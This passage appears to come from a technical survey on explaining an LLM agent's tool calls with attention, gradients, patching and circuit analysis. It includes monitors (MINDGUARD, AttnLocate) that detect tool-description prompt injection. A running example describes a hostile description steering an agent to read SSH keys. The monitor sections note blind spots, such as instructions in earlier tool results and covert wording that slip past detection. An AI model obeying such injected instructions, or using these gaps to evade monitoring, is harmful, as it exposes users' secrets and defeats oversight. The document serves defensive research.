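The scores can also depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies the first two numbers first, the equal-split rule gives the three numbers relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24 in both programs.

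### Attention times gradient

A simpler combination is to multiply each attention weight by its own gradient:

aⱼ · ∂z/∂aⱼ

The gradient shows whether z would rise or fall if the head gave the token slightly more weight. For the single head, ∂o/∂aⱼ is the projected value vⱼ, so the score is the contribution aⱼvⱼ, which ranked "key" first in the earlier example. In a full model, the gradient also passes through the later layers, so the score partly reflects what they did with the information the head copied.

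### The missing sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a span of text that promoted an action from one that opposed it. Suppose the operator's instructions include "never open SSH keys" and the agent opens one anyway. The model may have attended strongly to that instruction even if it made opening the key less likely, so the prohibition could rank as the main source of the action by attention score.

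*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) measured how much individual attention heads in Qwen3-8B raise or lower the score of the token that opens a tool call. One head in layer 33 contributed 24.58 to that score on average when the prompt asked the model to carry out a task, but 11.13 when it asked for an analysis. The head attends to the instructions on how to format a call, which were the same in both cases.

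#### The faithfulness violation test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test of whether an explanation gets the sign right. It takes the input feature x* with the largest score w(x*), ignoring its sign, removes that feature, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer ŷ:

ΔC = f(x)_ŷ − f(x without x*)_ŷ

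A violation occurs if w(x*) · ΔC is negative. Attention weights are always positive, so a violation means that removing the most-attended feature made the model more confident. This happens in the three-token example because masking the line break raises the output.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets and averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature. To find out why attention times gradient did well, they also multiplied the attention weights by the gradient's sign alone or its size alone. The table gives the share of violations for reviews, news stories and questions about images.

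| Score | Reviews | News | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention times the gradient's sign | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention times the gradient's size | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient reduced violations at least as much as multiplying it by the gradient's sign, even though using the size never produces negative scores. Much of the problem with raw attention therefore came from identifying the wrong feature, rather than from giving the right feature the wrong sign.

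These results come from recurrent and convolutional classifiers and small models for images and text. Violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers, and attention times gradient did worse on transformers than on the simpler designs. An agent's model is much deeper than any of these, so the 2% figure is probably too optimistic for tool calls.

Methods for larger models don't always preserve the sign. Achtibat and colleagues point out that one version of attention times gradient keeps only positive values, which hides any evidence against the output. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, combines attention, value vectors and gradients, and also sets negative scores to zero. Even a score that keeps its sign may not match the effect of masking, as with the line break, whose contribution was positive.

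### Results on language models

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on Llama 2-7B by replacing tokens in order of their scores, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. They measured faithfulness as the area between the two confidence curves. A study by You and colleagues instead measured how well scores correlate with leave-one-out on BERT, using sentences from film reviews. Both studies include CP-LRP, an earlier form of relevance propagation that treats attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors.

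| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | BERT, correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | – |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | −0.05 |
| Rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | – |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.52 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.22 |

Rollout does worse than random scores on Llama 2 but quite well once gradients are included. AttnLRP does best on Llama 2, while CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on BERT. You et al. attribute part of the difference to the softmax rule in AttnLRP, which relies on a local slope and so misses large effects. The measures also test different things. On longer reviews, leave-one-out scored only 3.14 on a measure similar to that of Achtibat et al., compared with 6.75 for CP-LRP, because the effects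 of removing single tokens don't predict the effect of removing many at once. A method can therefore score best on the usual faithfulness test and still poorly predict the effect of removing one particular span.

On newer models, plain gradients sometimes do worse than chance. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four classification tasks. It kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens, removed the rest, and measured how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random 20%. In 18 of 56 cases, the top-scoring tokens did worse than random ones more than half the time. Most of these cases used gradients, which sometimes ranked words like "a" above "gorgeous" in a film review. Attention averaged over all heads and layers did better than gradients on short reviews and about the same on long ones.

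Whether attention or gradients score higher can depend on how tokens are removed. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted tokens, attention in Llama 3.2 beat a random choice of tokens 86.4% of the time on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When they instead replaced the tokens with words from other examples, attention did so only 42.6% of the time, while gradients reached about 83% with either method. Any claim that attention is more or less faithful than gradients should therefore be stated with the model, the task and the method of removal.

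Huang and Chan also found that an existing test can favor methods whose scores are larger on average, because it keeps more words for them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the test rated random scores at 0.132, attention at 0.052 and integrated gradients at 0.089. It kept about 80 words for the random scores and fewer than 20 for the other two. Huang and Chan corrected for this and compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In their test of whether the highest-scoring words are enough to preserve the output, all methods beat random scores on average, but none was clearly best. In their test of whether removing those words changes the output, raw attention from the last layer averaged 0.507 on one model, against 0.499 for random scores, and did slightly worse than random on the other.

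#### The attention consistency score

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tried to match relevance propagation without a backward pass. Their score, MACS, takes the strongest attention weight from any head in each layer and multiplies the results across layers. Leaving out a minor adjustment for attention to earlier output, the score of token i is

Cᵢ = Πₗ (0.8 · maxₕ aᵢ⁽ˡʰ⁾ + 0.2)

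The added 0.2 stops one layer with no attention from making the whole product zero. They tested the score on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions about short texts. In the table, "finding the answer" measures how highly a method ranks the words of the correct answer. "Faithfulness" measures how much closer the model's output stays to the original when the least important tokens are removed first than when the most important are. The memory and speed figures come from a separate summarising task.

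| Method | Finding the answer | Faithfulness | Peak memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 16.1 GB | 7.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 42.6 GB | 3.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 24.1 GB | 3.49 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 18.0 GB | 5.69 |

MACS is about as faithful as AttnLRP and adds 1.9 GB of memory, compared with AttnLRP's 8 GB. MACS also leads at finding the answer, but this is weaker evidence, because a method can score well by marking the right passage whether or not the model used it. Lan and colleagues also took each method's best result over all the output steps, which an operator couldn't do without already knowing the answer.

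If the model picks up an injected instruction through only one layer, MACS would rank it far below text that receives moderate attention in every layer. In a model with 32 layers, a token with a weight of 0.1 in every layer scores about 10,000 times higher than one with a weight of 0.9 in a single layer and zero elsewhere. Like any score built only from attention weights, MACS also can't show whether a token supported or opposed the output.

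None of these comparisons includes tool calls, so MACS and AttnLRP need the same check as AT2 against ablations of an agent's own calls.

### Using gradients during an agent's run

Serving software doesn't normally keep the intermediate values that a backward pass needs, so the operator has to run the saved context and call through the model again. Achtibat and colleagues save memory by storing only some of these values and recomputing the others, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so the total is about four forward passes, compared with 21 for leave-one-out ablation on 20 spans. Integrated gradients with 16 points take about as long as 48 forward passes, which is hard to justify when ablation is faster and measures the effect directly.

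One backward pass can explain the log probability of the whole tool call. Explaining each token separately takes one pass per token, which *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) describes as prohibitively slow for long contexts. As a compromise, an operator could run one pass for the tool's name and another for its arguments. AT2 takes even less compute, so it makes sense to compute gradients only for calls whose attention scores look suspicious.

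Gradients have a clear advantage in hybrid models. A backward pass also goes through the linear-attention layers, which produce no attention weights to record, so it can detect influence there too.

Agreement between two scores adds the most confidence when they tend to fail for different reasons. Raw attention can highlight an attention sink or a prohibition, while gradients can miss a saturated input or highlight a function word. If an attention score and a signed relevance score both rank the hostile description first, and its relevance is positive, those errors are less likely to explain the ranking. Agreement between raw attention and attention times gradient adds less confidence because the second score is computed from the first.

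Attention and gradient-based attributions can miss the same path of influence, even though they work differently. If the agent copies a hostile instruction from a page into its notes and acts on the copy, the resulting call's attention may go mostly to the notes. A backward pass from the call can reach the page directly, but it can't follow the influence that passed through the notes, because choosing each token is a discrete step with no gradient. Both methods would then credit the notes and give the page too little credit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested a remedy that links the scores of each generated token to those of the tokens before it. On two question-answering datasets, this improved all five attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. All five had been missing influence that passed through the model's own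 output, so agreement among them would not have revealed the gap.

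## Intervening inside the model: patching, blocked attention and the choice of a tool

Removing the hostile description can show that it influenced the call, but not how. To trace the route, researchers change values inside the model while it runs. They copy a value from one run into another, or stop chosen tokens from attending to a span, and measure how the output changes.

### Patching the ReadFile call

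Activation patching needs two contexts that differ in one respect. In the SSH key case, the injected context contains the hostile instruction, and the neutral context has a harmless sentence about the tool's licence in its place. The replacement has the same number of tokens so that positions line up. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, describes the experiment as three passes through the model. The analyst runs the injected context and saves the internal values, runs the neutral context for comparison, then runs the neutral context again with one internal value replaced by the corresponding saved value.

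The usual measure is the difference z between two output scores, here ReadFile's score minus CreateDirectory's. The share of the action's score that the patch restores is

(z_patched − z_neutral) / (z_injected − z_neutral)

If z is 4 with the injected instruction, −2 with the neutral sentence and 1 after the patch, the copied value restores 3/6, or half, of the difference.

An analyst can copy the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one head, or something smaller. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller parts. A sweep over 32 layers and 50 positions takes 1,600 forward passes, though gradient-based approximations are faster. Restoring a large share of the score can be trivial. For example, copying the last token's residual stream after the final layer always restores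 the whole score, because that vector already contains the result of every earlier step.

The neutral context limits what the experiment can find. If the replacement sentence tells the agent to read a README file, both runs call ReadFile. Patching can then trace the choice of file, but not the choice of tool. Patching also misses any part of the model that works the same in both runs, such as the heads that handle the format of a tool call.

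Patching can separate where a head attended from what it copied, which a record of attention weights cannot do. In the earlier example of one head and three tokens, the head gave "key" a weight of 0.05, and its output along the ReadFile direction was 0.365. Suppose the neutral run has "licence" in that position, with a weight of 0.04 and a projected value of 0, and "directory" has a weight of 0.26. If everything else is unchanged, the output is 0.166.

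| Copied from the injected run | Output | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.166 | 0% |
| Attention weights only | 0.165 | −1% |
| Value vectors only | 0.326 | 80% |
| Both | 0.365 | 100% |

The head's attention pattern was almost the same in both runs, so comparing the two heat maps would have shown almost no change. Nearly all the difference between the runs came from the content the head copied.

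### Restoring a call and preventing it

The analyst can also patch in the other direction, copying a value from the neutral run into the injected one to see whether it prevents the call. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions answer different questions. Restoring the call shows that a value was sufficient in that context, and preventing it shows that the value was necessary. If two heads carry the instruction, the results depend on how the later layers combine them:

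| | Patch one head into the neutral run | Patch one head into the injected run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | Restores the call | Doesn't prevent the call |
| The call needs both heads | Doesn't restore the call | Prevents the call |

*PatchLens* takes an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere in the model. The bottom row shows why this can be wrong. The patched head may have carried half of what the call needed. An analyst who patches in only one direction can miss a head.

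### Blocking attention to a span

An analyst can also block only chosen tokens from attending to the span, in all heads and layers or just some. The span stays in the context, and all other tokens can still attend to it.

This can distinguish direct influence from relayed influence. The model might attend to the hostile instruction while writing the call, or it might already have copied the instruction into the vectors of the user's request and attend to those instead. In the invented results below, "the call's positions" means the token just before the call and the call's own tokens.

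| Positions blocked from attending to the hostile description | Probability of the call |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| The call's positions | 0.75 |
| All later positions except the call's | 0.15 |
| All later positions | 0.01 |

The call remains likely when its direct attention to the description is blocked, so most of the description's influence must have passed through other tokens. A monitor that reads only the call's attention weights would give the description a low score, even though the agent would almost never have made the call without the description. Blocking attention in a few layers at a time would show roughly where the model passed the instruction on.

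Blocking attention to a span also raises the other tokens' weights, so a useful control is to block a harmless span that received about the same amount of attention. If blocking the harmless span changes the tool call just as much, the original result is weak evidence that the hostile text influenced the call.

Path patching lets a copied value affect only one later component. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching can't tell apart. In the first, an earlier head affects the output through a later head. In the second, the earlier head affects the output directly, and the later head only strengthens or weakens the earlier head's signal.

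### A classic circuit and its backup heads

The best-known study of this kind is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). It examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". It worked backwards from the output to find the group of attention heads responsible, which researchers call a circuit.

Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to make the name-mover heads attend less to both mentions. The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. A few other heads make "Mary" a less likely output.

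A heat map of a name mover head would correctly show that the answer came from "Mary". It wouldn't show that the head attended there because John had been mentioned twice, which is why the model chose Mary. In an agent, a piece of text can likewise determine the choice of tool by turning attention away from something else, even if the tool call gives that text little attention.

The study also found backup name movers, which normally do not copy the name but start doing so when researchers disable the regular ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later measurement in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Disabling a head that adds 1.0 to the score of ReadFile might then lower that score by only 0.3. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that when part of a circuit needs only one of its inputs, it typically connects several backup paths for the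 same function. Blocking one route from the hostile description can therefore understate how much the model used the description, because the block may activate another route.

### From one head to an agent's action

Most patching experiments change one component at a time, and researchers then combine the results into an account of the whole circuit. This assumes that a head which adds 0.5 to a score would still add 0.5 if another head changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that single patches generally can't test this. Write y(A, B) for the output score with the original outputs of an earlier head A and a later head B, and A′ and B′ for their replacements. The test is whether

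[y(A′, B′) − y(A′, B)] − [y(A, B′) − y(A, B)]

is close to zero, which requires patching A while also controlling B. They ran it on an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

That is reassuring for this pair, although Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory. It covers only what happens after the name mover has produced its output, so the S-inhibition head may still determine where the name mover attends. They also analysed 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models. In 171 of them, the interaction they predicted between two parts of the model was more than ten times as visible, measured in mean square, when they patched both parts together. Anyone who explains a tool call through several heads should therefore patch some of them jointly.

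Aghzal, Geva and colleagues tried these methods on a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*. The agent had to choose from a list of the actions available on a page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. Often it tried to use a search box that didn't exist. After corrupting the context, they restored the values at the action list, which recovered up to 0.36 of the probability of the correct output. Restoring the values at the task description recovered less than 0.02. This showed that the list influenced the agent's choice, but not which of the list's properties did so.

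They couldn't easily build matched pairs of runs either. Removing the valid action the agent had chosen produced an invented action in only 38% of cases, and after that step the two runs went to different pages. The SSH key call is easier to investigate because its two contexts differ by one sentence and the comparison can stop at the call, but many agent failures have no such sentence to replace.

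### Why a head attended where it did

Attribution graphs go further than single patches by mapping a whole run. The nodes are features, which are directions inside the model that respond to something recognisable, such as a first name. The edges show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the standard way to build one. The researchers replace the feed-forward networks with trained substitutes made of features, then hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the run, so the contributions can be added together.

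Freezing the attention patterns also removes part of the explanation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for an image generator, notes that the graphs show where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there. For the SSH key call, such a graph could connect the hostile sentence to ReadFile without explaining why the heads attended to that sentence rather than the user's request.

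*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to fill this gap. If the query and the key are each written as a sum of features, their match is a sum over pairs of features, plus a remainder that the features don't capture. In an invented example, a match of 4.5 between the start of the tool call and the hostile sentence includes 2.5 from "about to act" paired with "instruction" and 1.7 from "directory" paired with "directory". The head would then have attended to the sentence more because it was an instruction than because of its topic.

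They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An ordinary graph shows only that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". Using the new method, they found that the heads attended to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the attention calculation in 3% to 10% of heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

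Other heads seemed to compensate here too. When Kamath and colleagues froze attention in the heads they weren't changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. Their method also explains each match separately, but a head's attention depends on how all the matches in a row compare, so an analyst still has to work out by hand why the head did not attend elsewhere.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for that competition by recomputing the whole row of attention weights. They remove the signals that earlier components wrote into the two tokens, starting with the largest contributors, until the head's attention weight falls below a threshold. This needs only one ordinary run and no neutral context. They found short descriptions that fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only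 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest model they tested. In GPT-2, the circuits also depended heavily on the order of the names, so an explanation of one prompt may not hold for another with the same meaning.

The analyst can instead start from a suspected feature. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) do this in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They compare query-key pairs that share the feature with pairs that don't, while keeping other features the same. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, they calculated how much of a query-key match a known feature explains and how much it leaves unexplained. Any untested feature stays in the unexplained part, and the method has trouble when several features share the same few dimensions of a head.

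A single head may also be the wrong unit to explain. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the learned matrices of a model with only four layers and 67 million parameters into small parts, and found attention computations spread over several heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces this spread by training a model to attend to fewer tokens. In the resulting version of GPT-2, explaining 90% of the connections in a graph took 3.4 times fewer heads. Retraining makes the model easier to explain but doesn't explain the original one.

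Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes some of this work available as a public tool. It offers graphs, built by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University for Qwen3-1.7B, that show why a feature attends from one position to another. These studies mostly used short prompts, whereas an agent's context has thousands of tokens and its call depends on many heads. Tracing the attention behind a real tool call is therefore still a research project.

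### The correct tool had the most attention, but the model chose another

Chen's *Looking Is Not Picking*, the study of wrong tool choices mentioned earlier, combined recorded attention with interventions. It tested three models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 300 tasks each from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark. The software forced each tool's name in turn and selected the one the model gave the highest probability. Across the three models, 198 of the 900 choices were wrong.

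Chen scored each tool by summing the attention from the prompt's last token to the tool's description, then averaging over heads and layers. This score ranked the correct tool first in 80% of the failures, compared with 21% by chance. In about 90% of the failures, it ranked the correct tool above the one the model chose.

Chen then tried to repair the failures. Some repairs changed the prompt, and others acted inside the model. The main one added a constant δ to every match with the correct tool's description, in every head and layer. If the description previously had a share a of a head's attention, its new share is

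a·exp(δ) / (1 − a + a·exp(δ))

Another repair added a steering vector, a direction pointing towards the correct tool, to the residual stream.

| Repair | Failures repaired | Correct choices broken |
|---|---|---|
| Boost attention to the correct description (δ = 8) | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| Add a steering vector | 90.9% | 1.9% |
| Raise the output score of the correct name | 59.1% | 0% |
| Boost the description but not the tool's name | 43.9% | 38.7% |
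| Put the correct tool first in the prompt | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Repeat the correct tool in the prompt | 16.7% | 4.1% |

Chen reports that no change to the prompt repaired more than 23%. Chen concludes that the model had found the correct tool and failed only in turning that information into a choice, a step Chen calls the readout.

All six repairs require knowing the correct answer, and they differ greatly in strength. Setting δ = 8 raises a description's share of a head's attention from 5% to 99%, for example, while repeating the description changes its share far less. Some of the gap between 17% and 91% may therefore reflect how strongly each repair intervenes rather than where. But strength probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because δ = 1 also repaired many errors, even though it raises a 5% share only to 13%. When the models wrote calls freely, they named the wrong tool in 7% of tasks,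 and δ = 1 repaired 56% of those errors.

Chen also argues that, because the attention boost and the steering vector repaired largely the same failures, they exposed the same bottleneck. Of the failures that at least one method repaired, both repaired 87%. But for two unrelated methods that each repair 90.9% of failures, that figure would be about 83% by chance, so the overlap adds little evidence.

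#### Copied names and late layers

A tool's description includes its name, and boosting attention to the name could make the model copy it. When Chen left the name out of the boost, the repair rate fell to 43.9%, and the boost turned so many correct choices into wrong ones that overall accuracy dropped from 78% to 57%. Copying therefore seems important to how the boost works, although it doesn't account for all of the repairs.

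Tool names matter less for the recorded attention. Chen measured how well the attention margin (the correct tool's score minus the average of the others) separated correct from incorrect calls. The margin had an AUROC of 0.893 when read from the tokens of the finished call. Leaving the names out of both the call and the descriptions lowered this only to 0.877. When the margin was read from the last token of the prompt, the AUROC was 0.787.

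The boost worked best in late layers. On artificial tasks with two models, boosting only the last quarter of the layers raised the share of correct choices from 82% to 99%. Boosting all layers raised it only to 84%, and boosting either of the first two quarters lowered the correct tool's probability. A boost can therefore have opposite effects in different layers, which an average over layers would hide.

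The same kind of intervention can almost block attention. In tests with six tools, the models chose the correct tool 19% of the time with δ = −12 on its description, close to the 17% expected by chance, and 97% of the time with δ = 12. Phi-3.5-mini ignored the modified mask, so the intervention had no effect on it. Before reporting that blocking attention had no effect, an analyst should check that the model applied the mask.

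#### A selector that fails over several steps

Chen also built a selector that doesn't need the correct answer. When a model's two most probable tools have similar probabilities, the selector picks whichever of the three most probable tools gets the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% on the first benchmark and from 75.9% to 90.7% on Seal-Tools, another benchmark of single calls.

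These figures cover only the tool's name. When the models wrote their calls freely, the boost that worked best for names (δ = 2) repaired 13% of complete calls and broke 13%. The study therefore offers no evidence about why an agent chose a particular file path, as in the SSH key case.

The selector also failed on tasks with several steps, lowering accuracy by 27 points on airline bookings from the benchmark τ-bench. In the two models that made enough errors to measure, the attention margin before the call had AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.73. But boosting attention still raised the correct tool's probability on these tasks, from 0.06 to 0.85 over the range of δ.

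### A lever and an explanation

Chen writes that the objection "attention is not explanation" does not apply "because we *manipulate* attention". This argument is the weakest part of the study, because Jain and Wallace also manipulated attention weights, as did Serrano and Smith, and both pairs reached sceptical conclusions. An intervention can support or undermine an explanation, depending on what it tests.

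Chen's boost clearly shows that giving the correct tool much more attention makes the model choose it. But a particular call may have had another cause, so explaining it requires showing that the attention pattern in that run accounts for the model's choice.

In most of the 198 failures, the recorded pattern pointed to a tool the model did not call. The difference between influencing a choice and predicting it was even clearer in the airline tasks, where boosting attention changed the choice but the natural pattern predicted it poorly.

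Chen has good evidence that these failures were not simply cases of too little attention to the correct tool, and acknowledges that the causal status of raw attention is disputed. But Chen's measure averages over all heads, and the few heads that determined the call may have attended to the wrong tool while hundreds of others attended to the correct one. If so, attention could still explain the failures, but the average would not show it.

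Steering vectors have the same limitation. Aghzal and colleagues found a steering vector that repaired 85% of the web agent's invented actions but also turned 7% of its valid actions into invented ones. When they changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list, the repair rate fell to 58%. The vector was useful for control, but it partly reflected the list's format and did not show why the agent invented actions.

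To test the natural pattern, a researcher would need interventions closer to it. For each failure, they could block attention to the called tool's description and, separately, to the correct tool's, then check whether the attention scores had predicted which block would change the choice more. For a single disputed call, such as the one to ReadFile, each block would take only one more pass. The researcher could also copy the attention weights from a successful run into a matched failure. Chen reports neither test.

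## Monitors that trace tool calls to their source

A monitor that runs alongside an agent must judge each tool call from a single run, usually within a second, so it has no time for patching experiments. MINDGUARD, by Wang and colleagues, does this by comparing a ratio with a threshold. AttnLocate, by Gao and colleagues, uses a small trained network to mark the words that guided the call, then applies a separate rule about who may give instructions. In their developers' tests, both catch more than nine in ten hijacked calls on average. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers decided that a call was hijacked and on how rare hijacked calls are in practice.

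### From attention weights to a ratio

After the model writes a tool call, MINDGUARD uses its sink filter and squared weights to compute attention scores for the user's query, each tool description and each earlier result. It arranges these scores in a graph. An arrow runs from each of these spans, u, to each part of the call, v (the tool's name or the argument values), and its weight w(u, v) is the attention score.

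A fixed limit on these scores would not work, because servers offer different numbers of tools with descriptions of different lengths and styles. Wang and colleagues instead compare each uncalled tool with the two sources that ought to matter:

ratio(u, v) = w(u, v) / (w(user's query, v) + w(called tool, v))

If the ratio exceeds a threshold τ for either part of the call, MINDGUARD raises an alarm and identifies tool u as the source. In the SSH key case, suppose the scores for the choice of ReadFile are 0.30 for the hostile description, 0.25 for the user's request and 0.35 for ReadFile's own description. The ratio is then 0.30/(0.25 + 0.35) = 0.5, so the monitor would stop the call at τ = 0.3 but allow it at τ = 0.7.

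The ratio does not cover every attack. If the agent calls the hostile tool, that tool's description counts as a legitimate source and lowers every other ratio. Wang and colleagues study attacks that never need such a call. *Think Twice Before You Act* separately confirms that a description can steer an agent that never chooses the tool, and finds that existing defences against prompt injection transfer poorly to this attack. The graph includes the results of earlier calls but the ratio does not, so an instruction hidden in a web page the agent has read cannot trigger an alarm, however high its score.

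The same omission could cause false alarms. Suppose a user asks the agent to write to the address given in a file, and the recipient argument has scores of 0.80 for the file's contents, 0.05 for the request, 0.05 for the email tool and 0.06 for an unrelated calendar tool. The calendar tool's ratio is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6, although most of the attention went to the file. Wang and colleagues took their clean test calls from the first turn of each conversation, when there are no earlier results, so those calls could not reveal this problem.

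An ordinary mistake might also look like an attack. In most of the wrong tool choices that Chen studied, the model gave the correct tool the most attention but called another one. The correct tool would then be an uncalled tool with a high score. Chen computed the scores differently, so it is unclear how often this would push the ratio over the threshold.

Wang and colleagues also prove that any call that passes their check satisfies a formal security policy. But the proof defines a tool's influence as its attention score, so it only restates that the scores were below the threshold and doesn't guarantee anything about causal influence.

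### MINDGUARD's results

The main test used MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions based on real servers. Wang and colleagues inserted each hostile tool at a random place in the list so that its position would not reveal it. They compared the poisoned calls with harmless calls from the same poisoned contexts, where the agent had ignored the hostile instruction, and with harmless calls from ToolACE, a collection of ordinary requests with no hostile text.

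| Model | Share of MCPTox calls poisoned | Average precision, clean contexts | Average precision, poisoned contexts | AUROC, poisoned contexts | Correct tool named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 8% | 99.4% | 93.4% | 0.991 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8b with reasoning | 32% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0.987 | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-14b | 8% | 97.0% | 87.1% | 0.963 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14b with reasoning | 37% | 97.9% | 92.9% | 0.950 | 97.5% |
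| Phi-4 with reasoning | 77% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 0.908 | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7b | 13% | 94.4% | 81.6% | 0.947 | 100% |
| Gemma2-9b | 18% | 99.2% | 94.7% | 0.981 | 100% |

Mistral-7b's average precision falls from 94.4% to 81.6% when the harmless calls also come from poisoned contexts. The two sets of harmless calls were about the same size (542 and 571), so the drop must come from harder cases. A hostile description evidently attracts attention even when the agent ignores it. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning, a threshold of 0.5 produced false alarms on 1.9% of harmless calls from clean contexts and 7.1% of those from poisoned ones. An operator might welcome the extra alarms because they point to a real attack, but they are wrong as explanations of the calls, since the agent had done what the user asked.

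Average precision is a poor way to compare these models because it rises with the share of poisoned calls. A monitor that ranked Phi-4's calls at random would score about 77%. Phi-4 has an average precision of 96.8% but the lowest AUROC in the table. Wang and colleagues attribute Mistral's low average precision mainly to how rarely the attacks on it succeeded.

The monitor finds the source of an argument more easily than the reason for choosing a tool. At τ = 0.5 on Qwen3-8b with reasoning, it caught 95.1% of attacks on arguments but 75.3% of attacks on tool choice, a group that includes the SSH key case.

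Less explicit instructions also have lower ratios. An instruction to permanently delete an email before marking it as read, which didn't name the deletion tool, had a ratio of 0.51. An instruction to add 25 to the longitude of a driving destination had a ratio of 0.38. A threshold of 0.3 would catch both but would also flag 8.2% of clean calls. Wang and colleagues report that agents mostly ignore such covert instructions.

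They also converted attacks from two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and RAS-Eval, into poisoned descriptions. Pooled over all models, average precision was 98.9% on InjecAgent and 97.7% on RAS-Eval. Some single-model results are based on very few attacks. For example, Gemma's perfect score on InjecAgent comes from four poisoned calls.

MINDGUARD did far better than the alternatives in the comparison, but the test was a poor fit for some of them. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning, MINDGUARD caught 96.5% of poisoned calls with a false-positive rate of 5.2%. LLM-Guard, which scans text for injections, flagged 33.2% of the poisoned calls and 36.1% of the normal ones. Every context contained a hostile description, so a perfect scanner would have flagged every call and had a false-positive rate of 100%. LLM-Guard's weakness in this test was missing about two thirds of the hostile descriptions. CaMeL and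 PFI, which isolate the results of tool calls, flagged nothing because they treat tool descriptions as trusted.

### A network that marks the guiding words

AttnLocate also reads attention from the finished call, but it looks for the instruction itself instead of scoring whole descriptions. For each token of the external text, it computes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the attention from the call's tokens, plus a learned average. If four call tokens give the word "id_rsa" weights of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.20, the mean is 0.06, the maximum 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.08. A word that gets 0.06 from all four has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0. The network can therefore distinguish a word that the model copied once from one that mattered throughout the call.

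The network is a one-dimensional U-Net, a design that compresses the sequence to relate distant parts of the context and then restores its full length to find exact boundaries. At each token, it estimates whether the token belongs to a guiding instruction, how far the token is from each end of that instruction, and how close it is to the middle. AttnLocate takes the token with the best combined score and reads the span from its estimated ends. A separate output estimates whether any external instruction guided the call, and if this estimate falls below a threshold, AttnLocate reports no span. It never reports more than one span, so if two injected instructions worked together, it would identify at most one.

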